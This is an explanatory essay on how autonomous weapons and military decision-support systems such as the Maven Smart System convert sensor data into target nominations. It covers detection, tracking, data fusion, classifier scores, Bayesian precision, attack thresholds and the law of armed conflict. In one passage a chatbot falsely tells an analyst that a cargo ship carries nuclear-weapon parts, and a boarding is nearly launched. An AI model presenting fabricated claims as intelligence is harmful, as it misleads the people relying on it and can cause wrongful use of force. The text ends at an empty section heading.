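# How data processing and human judgement produce the targets of autonomous weapons

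## What an autonomous weapon needs to know before it can attack

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It may be a drone, a missile, a ship's gun or an uncrewed ground vehicle. People decide in advance what kind of thing it should strike, and the weapon's sensors and software then determine which particular thing of that kind it hits. As Anews points out in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the user may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when, or where.

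Someone or something has to answer four questions before a vehicle on a road in a war zone may be attacked. The first is whether a vehicle is there at all, rather than a decoy or a stray radar echo. The second is where it is now and where it will be when a missile arrives, precisely enough to spare a farmhouse beside the road. The third is what it is, since a mobile rocket launcher and a lorry can be about the same length. The fourth is whether the law permits an attack on it, which depends partly on things a drone's camera may never show, such as who is inside and what they are doing. A soldier with binoculars considers these questions together. For a machine, people have to build in a way of answering each one or answer it themselves beforehand.

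A weapon "knows" the answers only in the sense that its memory holds data, and that data can be very limited. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives on its target). A crew can launch the Harpy without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off. The Harpy therefore establishes that a target exists, where it is and what it is from one radio signal, which carries no information about who is near the antenna. Its designers and operators settled in advance whether hostile radars, as a class, could lawfully be attacked.

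### Who picks the target

Definitions of autonomous weapons usually start from the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the current wording, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", where "engage" means attack. The definition depends on who picks the target, not on whether the weapon uses artificial intelligence. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a given area qualifies, as the reference entry *Warfare* (2026) points out, while a drone that uses neural networks does not if a pilot chooses what it hits. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before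 "operator", but this seems to matter little, since the directive elsewhere defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) records in a working paper.

Under the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It is unclear how specific a group has to be. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, they are looking for tanks that supposedly belonged to the group the operator chose, and it is unclear whether the operator can still be said to have selected each target.

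No treaty defines an autonomous weapon, and the Congressional Research Service, writing before September 2026, found no agreed definition in use in international forums. That changed only partly in September, when a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report with what its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called a working characterization. The group was working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the text classifies a system by what it can do, whatever purpose its makers intended. He also said that the personnel planning or carrying out an attack have chosen the target if they have themselves determined a group, such as a particular formation, but that the system is an autonomous weapon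 if they name only a category and it finds the members. This distinction bears on the scattered tanks, but it does not settle how to treat a formation that has broken up.

The text is not binding, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening it in the final session, when references to predictability and explainability were removed. In November 2026, the treaty's member states allowed two more years to develop an instrument but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The characterization may therefore change again.

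Sari has a more basic objection to how delegates argued. The December 2025 draft by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2025) described weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. The group had dropped "identify" in May and then restored it. In Sari's account, people cannot fully delegate either identifying or selecting to a machine. Before launch, they choose the criteria for a category, build the target profile (the pattern of sensor readings or data that the system treats as a target) and set how confident a match must be. After launch, the machine finds an object and compares it with the profile. The machine's own contribution is to apply the category to a particular object, and at this step it can mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher.

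Much of the disagreement over whether autonomous weapons exist yet is about how to define them. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bareis and Bächle call fully autonomous weapons largely a conceptual possibility, but they mean weapons completely beyond human control. Just Security observes that the Harpy of the early 1990s arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

### From finding to assessing

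Militaries divide an attack into steps, which for targets that appear at short notice are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. A sensor detects the vehicle on the road (find), and a person or a machine works out its position (fix) and follows it as it moves (track). Targeting means confirming what the vehicle is, checking it against the law and the commander's orders, and choosing a weapon. Engaging is the attack itself. Exploiting means collecting any intelligence the strike produces, and assessing means judging whether the strike worked and what else it damaged.

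Planned attacks go through a longer process. Sari describes NATO's, in which political guidance limits which sets of targets anyone may consider. Analysts find and describe individual targets, and others test the intelligence and check that each target is a lawful objective. Commanders then rank the remaining targets. Just before the attack, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

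The steps from detecting a target to attacking it are also called the kill chain. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists steps that engineers have automated, including tracking targets, ranking them, pointing them out to an operator, timing the shot and guiding the munition to the target. The US military eventually fielded weapons that combined all the steps in the chain.

The early steps produce an operational picture, the current set of located, tracked and labelled objects on which a commander or a weapon acts. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, for *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI gives commanders "the most current and accurate operational picture possible" and does not select or strike targets autonomously. A headquarters may combine data from satellites and drones with intercepted calls and old reports, while a munition in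 flight may have only a few numbers about one patch of ground. In either case, anything missing from the picture, such as a family in the back of a lorry, does not affect what the commander or weapon does next unless someone supplies that information from outside.

A decision-support system is software that helps to build and use this picture by finding, ranking or recommending targets for a person to approve. It can carry out most of the targeting process without being an autonomous weapon, because the person still selects the targets.

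Specialists describe a person's role in an attack in terms of a loop. With a person *in* the loop, no attack happens until that person acts. With a person *on* the loop, the machine attacks unless the person stops it. With the person *out* of the loop, nobody follows the individual attack, or nobody could intervene in time. Writers disagree on how these phrases correspond to the official categories. Just Security equates "on the loop" with the Pentagon's operator-supervised weapons, which the directive counts as autonomous. *Warfare* uses the same phrase to mean semi-autonomous, and its example is a rifle that will not fire unless a human has selected the target. It also questions whether the boundary is sharp. A crew may be able to switch off the US Navy's Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome, but it cannot watch and react nearly as fast as the machine. It is more useful to ask whether a system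 would fire if the person did nothing.

The same drone can be classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on the measure used. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, which Just Security cites, that the operator must make the final call on every attack. The drone looks like an autonomous weapon by the measure of capability that In den Bosch described. Just Security also considers what the user authorises the machine to do, and classes the drone as semi-autonomous in practice. A change of settings or orders may be enough to move it from one category to the other.

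Evidence about decision-support systems is relevant to autonomous weapons because both have to detect an object, locate it and sort it into a category, often with the same sorts of sensor and machine-learning methods. If a classifier mistakes lorries for launchers when it advises an analyst, there is no reason to expect it to do better inside a missile. But the evidence applies only to how objects are labelled, because with decision support a person reviews the label before an attack. How much that review matters depends on what the person does. An analyst who approves everything in a few seconds adds little, but an attentive one with other sources may catch the mistake, so a weapon with the same error rate and no reviewer would hit more wrong targets. Error rates measured in a decision-support system also can't be applied directly to a weapon, because a headquarters system may draw on weeks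 of records, while a munition has only its own seeker and perhaps a minute.

### Status, conduct and use

The law of armed conflict makes some people lawful targets because of their status and others because of their conduct. An enemy soldier is generally a lawful target because he belongs to the army, even while he is asleep or cooking, unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A civilian loses protection from attack only while he takes a direct part in the fighting. Similarly, a tank is a military objective by nature, while a school or a delivery van can become one by use, if a headquarters moves into the school or the van carries ammunition.

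Sensors record shape, heat, movement and radio signals, but not membership of an army. They also capture only fragments of conduct. For example, a man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain. The software therefore has to rely on proxies for the features that matter in law. Sari makes this point about the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that matches its camera images against characteristics it has learned for types of target. Appearance is a fairly good proxy for identifying a tank, because few other things look like one. It is close to useless for identifying a van full of ammunition, because the van looks the same empty.

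The effects of these weapons are hard to foresee and limit. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed in its working paper for the September talks to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature. This would limit the weapons to targets whose appearance is the most reliable guide to their legal status, but appearance could still mislead. In Sari's example, the rule that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not help anyone tell a launcher from an ice-cream van. Similarly, the outline of a tank does not show whether its crew is climbing out with raised hands.

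### From radar guns to machine learning

Bareis and Bächle trace the idea of self-directing weapons to the cybernetics of the 1940s, the study of control by feedback. Defences such as Phalanx put the idea into practice, using radar to find incoming missiles and shooting at them faster than a crew could. Identifying targets from data is comparatively easy here, because radar measures speed and direction, and an object racing towards a warship is usually, though not always, a threat. American policy stayed close to this case for years. An older version of the US Department of Defense's directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and it excluded human beings as targets.

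After the 1991 Gulf War, the US armed forces digitised their communications, and planners adopted what they called network-centric warfare, the attempt to win by linking every sensor, weapon and headquarters. The network let a ship or a pilot act on a contact that someone else's radar had found. If that contact had already been mislabelled, they received the error too.

Drones multiplied after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their cameras could film a road for hours. They soon produced far more video than analysts could watch. Software that detected vehicles and people automatically could help analysts work through the backlog, and in 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to the footage.

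Weapons themselves have since begun to use the same techniques. According to Just Security, the drones with which Ukraine struck Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight and pick out targets by machine vision after losing the radio link, although operators had chosen the final groups of targets on their screens. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian munition, the V2U, as able to find and attack targets with no operator. This is one side's description of the other's weapon, and it concerns the V2U's abilities more than its use in any known strike. American doctrine is also gradually moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved revised targeting principles, which it did not publish but Bloomberg reviewed. They describe current practice, in which a human starts each action, and later systems in which AI would start it and a human would monitor. On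 30 September the US defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

No single kind of evidence covers the whole path from sensor to strike. Technical descriptions can show where in the processing a sensor reading becomes a label. Law and doctrine help establish what people decide about targets before the weapon is launched, and theoretical work addresses whether a label describes something already there or helps to make it a target. Recognition tests measure how often the machine is right, and experiments on operators examine whether a person at the screen would notice when it is wrong. Leaked documents and testimony mostly concern systems that score people, and the main question about those systems is what data they used as a proxy for membership or conduct. Inquiries into mistaken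 attacks sometimes make it possible to trace a wrong label to its source. Field reports should establish whether weapons recognise targets by themselves in combat or are only advertised as doing so, and records of whole campaigns should show how much checking still happens when there are thousands of targets.

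## How sensor data become a target: the processing step by step

Between the sensor and the attack, software reduces a large amount of data to a small amount, often just a position, a label and a number. At each step it discards some of the data and adds guesses about things no sensor measured. Suppose a civilian lorry is carrying steel pipes under a tarpaulin along a country road at dusk. From above, it has roughly the length and outline of a mobile rocket launcher. A drone is filming the road from a few kilometres away, and a ground radar covers part of it.

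The steps below follow the usual order in general accounts. Engineers arrange them in different ways, and a modern neural network often detects and classifies an object in one pass. The exact workings of systems in service are mostly secret.

### From light and echoes to a track

The drone's camera records how much light or heat reaches it from each small patch of ground, many times a second. If each pixel covers a patch half a metre across, a lorry ten metres long and two and a half metres wide fills about a hundred pixels, and a person standing next to it fills one or two. The data contain no trace of the pipes under the tarpaulin, details smaller than a pixel or anything outside the frame, so later software cannot recover them. The radar measures the lorry's distance by timing the echo, and its speed towards or away from the antenna from a shift in the echo's frequency. Turning wheels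 and tank tracks add different faint patterns to the echo, which can help to distinguish them. The radar does not register colour or markings.

Next, a detector searches each frame for regions that stand out from the background or resemble objects in its training images. It draws a box around each region, scores the box, and discards it if the score is below a set value. A headquarters may store the whole video, but often only the remaining boxes go on to the next step. If the designers trained the detector only on vehicles, it draws no box around the farmhouse or the children on the verge. The detector infers that a hundred neighbouring pixels belong to a single object. This inference is usually right, but it can fail when two lorries park close together or when a shadow makes one look longer.

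The box around an object in an image must then be converted into a position on the ground. Project Maven's early software passed its detections to Minotaur, a US Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculated an object's coordinates and showed it on a map, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. This calculation needs the drone's position, the camera's angle and the height of the ground, and an error in any of them carries over into the result. At a distance of five kilometres, a one-degree error in the camera angle shifts the lorry's calculated position by almost 90 metres, which might put it in the farmyard.

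The tracker then links detections from different moments into a track, a series that the system treats as one object. If a lorry is travelling at 20 metres a second and a new detection arrives every two seconds, the tracker looks about 40 metres further along the road and assigns whatever it finds there to the same track. For each track it stores a position, speed, heading, margin of error and identification number, but generally not the picture. Each link is an inference and can be wrong. For example, the lorry may drive under trees and stop there, and a similar lorry may come out half a minute later, at about the time the first was expected. If the tracker links the two, it attributes the first lorry's history to the second, and that history might include a stop at an ammunition depot.

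### Combining sources and choosing a label

Data fusion combines several sources into one estimate of what an object is and where it is. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, gives the example of a radar that measures a vehicle's speed as 45 miles an hour while a camera tracker measures 38. There could be two vehicles, or one seen from different angles and with different delays. Conventional software applies rules that engineers have tuned for each pair of sensors. If it merges the readings, the operational picture shows one vehicle with one speed, usually with no sign that the sensors disagreed. If it wrongly treats the readings as two vehicles, the picture includes one that does not exist.

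Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, expects militaries to hand more of this work to agents built on large language models. In these agents, the language model plans the steps, calls on other software and checks the results. Such an agent could read a patrol report alongside drone video, or send another sensor to look again when the data are poor. She argues that militaries should not use these agents for fusion in lethal operations, because the agent would interpret the data before any human judged them. She writes that it is unclear how far such use has gone, and that there is no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, a platform that joins thousands of sensors and weapons, has a language model at its core. She guesses that older systems probably just display the reading with the highest confidence, perhaps with a count of how many other sensors agreed.

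A classifier then assigns the object one label from its label set, a list that people drew up beforehand. For radar, it can compare the echo with a library of stored signatures and pick the best fit. For images, a neural network typically gives every label a score, and the scores add up to one. Suppose the labels are "lorry", "tank" and "launcher", and the pipe lorry scores 0.35, 0.03 and 0.62. The software may pass on only "launcher, 0.62", which leaves out the fairly high score for "lorry" and the features of the image that produced the scores. The classifier would also have to label a combine harvester as a lorry, a tank or a launcher, unless the designers had included a label for everything else. Real pictures of enemy equipment are often scarce, so engineers sometimes train classifiers on computer-generated ones, and the scores then depend partly on how realistic those pictures were.

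### How much a flag proves

It is tempting to read 0.62 as a 62% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. But the score mostly reflects how closely the vehicle resembles the training images of launchers, and the chance also depends on how many launchers there are on this road. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the system only has to separate military vehicles from all others, and that it flags a vehicle when the score passes a set value. Write M for "the vehicle is military" and F for "the system flags it":

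P(M given F) = P(F given M) × P(M) / [P(F given M) × P(M) + P(F given not M) × P(not M)]

In the formula, P(M) is the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines. P(F given M) is the sensitivity, the share of real targets that the system flags, and P(F given not M) is the false positive rate, the share of non-targets that it flags. The result is the precision, the share of flagged objects that are real targets.

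Suppose 10,000 vehicles use the road and 50 of them are military. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the system flags 45 of the military vehicles and 199 of the other 9,950. Only 45 of the 244 flagged vehicles are military, a precision of about 18%. The system has sorted almost 98% of all the vehicles correctly, but more than four in five of its flags are wrong, and the pipe lorry could easily be among them.

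The same software would be far more precise on a road with a larger share of military traffic. If half of the vehicles were military, about 98% of the flags would be right. People can also make the system stricter by raising the threshold, the score above which it flags or attacks. If a higher threshold cut the sensitivity to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.1%, the system would flag 30 military vehicles and about ten others on the original road. The precision would rise to 75%, but the system would miss 20 military vehicles.

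Early reports about Project Maven show how far apart these measures can be. Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One, reported that the algorithm was about 80% accurate one week after combat trials began. A Lawfare review of a book on the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The figures may refer to different versions of the software, but both could also be true of one version, since accuracy may count every object examined, while the share of wrong detections counts only the objects the software flagged.

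### When a second source adds nothing

The effect of further evidence is easier to follow in odds than in probabilities. Before any flag, the odds that a vehicle is military are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. A flag is 45 times as likely for a military vehicle as for any other (90% divided by 2%), so it raises the odds to 45 to 199, which is the same 18%. Suppose the first flag came from the camera, and the radar is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the camera. If the radar also flags the vehicle, the odds rise by another factor of 45, to 2,025 to 199, and the probability is about 91%. Of the vehicles the camera flagged, the radar also flags about 40 of the 45 military ones and about four of the 199 others.

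Suppose instead that the second source is a written report by an analyst who flagged vehicles by watching the camera's output. The report lists the same 244 vehicles, of which 45 are military, so it adds no new information and the probability that a flagged vehicle is military remains 18%. If the fusion software treats the report as independent of the camera, it multiplies the odds by 45 again and displays 91% for all 244 vehicles, including the 199 that are not military.

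Most real sources fall somewhere in between. An ordinary camera and an infrared one work differently, but a long load under a tarpaulin may cause a false alarm in both. If one in ten of the first camera's false alarms is certain to cause one in the second, and the second camera's false positive rate is 2% for the rest, both cameras wrongly flag about 23 civilian vehicles. The true probability for a vehicle that both flag is then 63%. Software that assumed independence would still show 91%, so even a modest overlap in mistakes makes the displayed probability far too high.

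An incident in 2026 shows how a chatbot's guess can be mistaken for independent intelligence. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which relays CNN, an American analyst asked a chatbot about a cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and answered, falsely, that the ship carried parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst did not notice the error and sent the claim up the chain of command in the format of an ordinary intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the boarding. No one has publicly linked this chatbot to the Maven system, but a fusion system that took in the report would have had no basis for discounting it unless it also recorded where each claim came from.

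### From a probability to an attack

In a decision-support system, a vehicle that passes the threshold becomes a nomination, an entry on a list for a person to approve. In an autonomous weapon, passing the threshold can start the attack. Once people have decided how bad each kind of mistake is, they can use elementary decision theory to calculate where the threshold should be. Let p be the probability that the vehicle is a real target, C_FP the loss assigned to a wrongful attack (a false positive) and C_FN the loss assigned to missing a real target (a false negative). Correct decisions have zero loss.

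Expected cost of attacking = (1 − p) × C_FP

Expected cost of holding fire = p × C_FN

Attacking has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Rearranging gives the rule:

Attack if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for attacking is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. A vehicle that two independent sensors have flagged just passes, at 91%, but one that only a single sensor has flagged falls far short, at 18%. To justify attacking at 18%, people would have to consider a missed target more than four times as bad as a wrongful attack.

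The formula assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the objects with a stated probability of 90% are real targets. A copied feed breaks this assumption, and in the example above it would lead to an attack on all 244 vehicles even at a threshold of 0.9. Raising the threshold offers little protection against that kind of error, because another copy raises the displayed probability as well. The formula also leaves out a third option, waiting and looking again, which is often sensible when a drone has fuel left and the lorry is unlikely to leave soon. The law also does not let a commander simply trade wrongful attacks against missed targets at a fixed rate.

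The person reviewing a nomination may not see much of the evidence behind it. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an artillery targeter who repeatedly clicked "accept" with little view of why the machine had flagged each item. Even a correct label may not be enough to identify a threat. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises reporting by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars on a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends. Maven's software detected the vehicle, and a ground commander called in an attack. The friends were killed and the farm worker lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If the software only labelled the object "vehicle", it was right, and the mistake was inferring that the vehicle was a threat.

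### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is the best-documented system that carries out most of these steps. It is a decision-support system that grew out of Project Maven. An early account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes how the project's staff labelled data, built the computing infrastructure, developed neural networks and collected users' comments all at the same time. People had labelled about 150,000 images by hand by December 2017, and the collection later grew to at least four million. Google, an early contractor, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over soon afterwards, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank. (Newsmax dates Palantir's arrival to 2024, which seems to be too late.)

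According to Lawfare, the first users, who were special operators, found the software useless and disconnected it. Their opinion improved somewhat when it began to help them detect people and vehicles. During one raid, an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

The Smart System was developed in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised every step from finding possible targets to firing at them. In the first exercise, in 2020, software found a tank in satellite images, a person approved it as a target and a rocket launcher received the order to fire. Accounts differ on whether the tank was inflatable or out of service. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on observation of one development exercise, describes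 90-day cycles in which companies revised the software and soldiers tried it out. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was doing worse because the weather had changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Sensitivity and the false positive rate therefore depend on the conditions as well as the software, so a figure measured on a clear day may not hold in fog.

CSIS distinguishes Maven's automatic target recognition, the software that finds and labels objects in images, from the Smart System, the platform that displays those labels alongside other data. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, called the Smart System "essentially an overlay", Newsmax reports. For the pipe lorry, the recognition software would draw a yellow box around the lorry in the drone video, and the Smart System would show the lorry on a map that also marks friendly forces and no-strike zones. An analyst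 could then confirm or reject the label.

The map draws on drone video, satellite images, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. Manson reported that the version used by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had 179 distinct data sources in 2024. Industry sources have told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since, but GZERO Media still put it at "more than 179" in May 2026. These counts don't show how many of the sources are independent. For example, an intercepted call, an analyst's summary of it and a database entry repeating the summary might count as three sources.

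Before the Smart System, analysts had to go from one terminal to another, sometimes collecting printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between "eight or nine systems". ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* later quoted him as saying "six, eight, ten". The old arrangement was slow, but it may have reminded people where each detection came from.

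Once a user has selected a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare how soon each could attack, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs, then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. These steps assume that the target was identified correctly, so the algorithm would still propose aircraft to strike a pipe lorry that had been mistaken for a launcher.

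The newest part is a layer of language models, which Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects to the Smart System. Users can ask questions in ordinary English, search documents they have uploaded and build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the agency that then ran its image analysis, told Manson that these models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. Officials say the system processes about six million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says that American forces used computer vision and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through the Smart System in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Central Command has confirmed that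 it used AI tools in the campaign but has not named the system.

Claude lost its place in the system after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that OpenAI has replaced it, while other accounts list models from several companies, including xAI. Whichever model is used, its answers are harder to check with the arithmetic above, because a detector's false positive rate can be calculated by counting its mistakes on labelled images, but there is no such rate for a paragraph about what a convoy is probably doing. The paragraph may also be based on the same yellow boxes that the analyst has already seen, in which case, like a copied feed, it is not independent confirmation.

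The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all of its commands.

### The same steps aboard a munition

A munition that finds its own target must do this work with little more than one camera or radar seeker and a target profile. If it starts its dive a kilometre from the pipe lorry and flies at 50 metres a second, it has 20 seconds before impact. It has no map of protected sites unless someone put one in its memory. If its image recognition resembles Maven's, changes in weather will probably affect it too.

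Twenty seconds of video at ten frames a second gives 200 frames, but they show the same tarpaulin from nearly the same direction, so whatever misleads the classifier in one frame will probably mislead it in the next. Software that treated the frames as independent would count much the same evidence repeatedly. With the sensitivity and false positive rate from the road example, it would put the probability of a target at 91% after two flags and 99.8% after three.

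A munition also cannot measure the base rate in the time it has. The people who launch it supply one when they choose where and when to send it. Over a road where scouts have just seen a military column, perhaps half of the vehicles are military, and about 98% of the vehicles the munition flags will be military. If a navigation error takes it to the next road, where one vehicle in 200 is military, only 18% of flagged vehicles will be military, even though the classifier's scores could be identical.

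A munition's view is narrow, but its image is current. A headquarters system may combine new video with old records, and the records may be wrong. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, three US senators have cited public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. The material the senators released does not independently establish this. A seeker that compares its current image with a target profile avoids the problem of old records, unless the profile is out of date or the munition is flying to coordinates taken from those records.

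### What a demonstration leaves out

Most of the public detail about the Smart System comes from people who build, buy or use it. CSIS relied partly on video demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. Palantir's 2023 demonstration of its language-model tools used an invented scenario and showed functions the company was still planning. Probasco left out details of the system because the military was still using it. According to Harper, Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that the result was "magic on the battlefield".

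A demonstration usually begins with a target chosen for the purpose. It can show that the parts of the system work together and that a user can get from a yellow box to a strike order in a few clicks, but not how many yellow boxes appeared around ordinary lorries on the same day. To work out the precision, an outsider would need the sensitivity, false positive rate and base rate in actual use, and the published accounts give none of these for the current system. They also give no way to check whether its confidence scores are calibrated or whether it detects that two feeds have a common origin.

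CSIS writes that the Smart System can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence is mainly about speed and staff numbers. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation for The Intercept, found no evidence that Maven's AI had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The Pentagon may well have better data that it has not published, but it is less clear that it will keep collecting such data for every system. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of the ten had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and three did not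 know whether anyone would monitor them continuously after deployment. Without such monitoring, a drop in performance like the one in the Scarlet Dragon exercises will be found only if a user happens to notice it.

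## Human choices made in advance: law, doctrine, labels and thresholds

By the time a drone films the pipe lorry, people have already decided much of what the software can report about it. Lawyers and diplomats have defined what soldiers may attack, and commanders have narrowed those definitions in their orders. Engineers have chosen the labels, and annotators have applied them to thousands of pictures. Someone has set a threshold, loaded or omitted a list of protected sites, and marked out an area and period of use. Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons both depend on these choices, but an analyst who reviews a decision-support system's nomination can still raise a doubt that nobody foresaw, while an autonomous weapon attacks on the basis of the advance choices alone.

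### Legal categories and orders

The rules that bear most directly on classification are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell lawful targets from civilians and civilian objects. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian or specially protected, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is either.

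Under Article 50 of the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 similarly presumes that houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes are civilian when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them. Read literally, the Article 52 presumption covers a lorry that might be carrying ammunition, but perhaps not an object that might be either a lorry or a rocket launcher. In that second case, the attacker has to rely on the duty to verify targets.

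The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, although many of its rules bind them as customary law. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual long stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. A 2023 revision instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when and against whom they may use force, and they can be stricter than the law. Soldiers can also hold back when neither the law nor their orders require it. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a story by Paul Scharre from his time with a sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. She was arguably taking a direct part in the fighting, so the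 law might have allowed the team to shoot her. The team did not shoot, but a machine built to attack everyone the law allows might have. To prevent that, someone would have had to anticipate such a child, write an exception for her and give the machine a way to recognise her.

### From a legal category to a target profile

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an ICRC position paper, gives the example of a target profile that combines the shape, heat signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. A legal category is a test that people apply to the facts of a situation. Designers choose a profile hoping that whatever matches it will also pass the legal test.

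A target profile works fairly well for an enemy radar. In a weapon like the Harpy, the profile can consist of signal features such as frequency and pulse timing. The ICRC counts military radars among the objects that are military by nature, and a radar is unlikely to become civilian between the launch and the strike. But the signal does not show whether destroying this radar would bring a definite advantage that day, or how many civilians are nearby. The number of civilians matters because the law also prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The enemy can also transmit a copy of the signal from a decoy. The people who launch the weapon have to deal with these problems by choosing when and where to use it.

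There is no comparable pattern for a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection if he means to sell them for his own profit, but loses it for as long as he is taking part if he means to help the enemy. A camera would record the same actions in both cases. Under guidance that the ICRC published in 2009, the test is whether an act is likely to cause a certain level of harm, whether it would cause that harm directly, and whether it is designed to help one side against the other. A sensor might provide some evidence about harm, but it cannot measure whether the act is designed to help one side.

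*Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by Maya Brehm for the British weapons-scrutiny organisation Article 36, argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to classify the person holding it as a target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. Signals of surrender are also ambiguous. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier lowering his rifle to give up may also move much like one about to raise it and shoot.

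### Labels and the people who apply them

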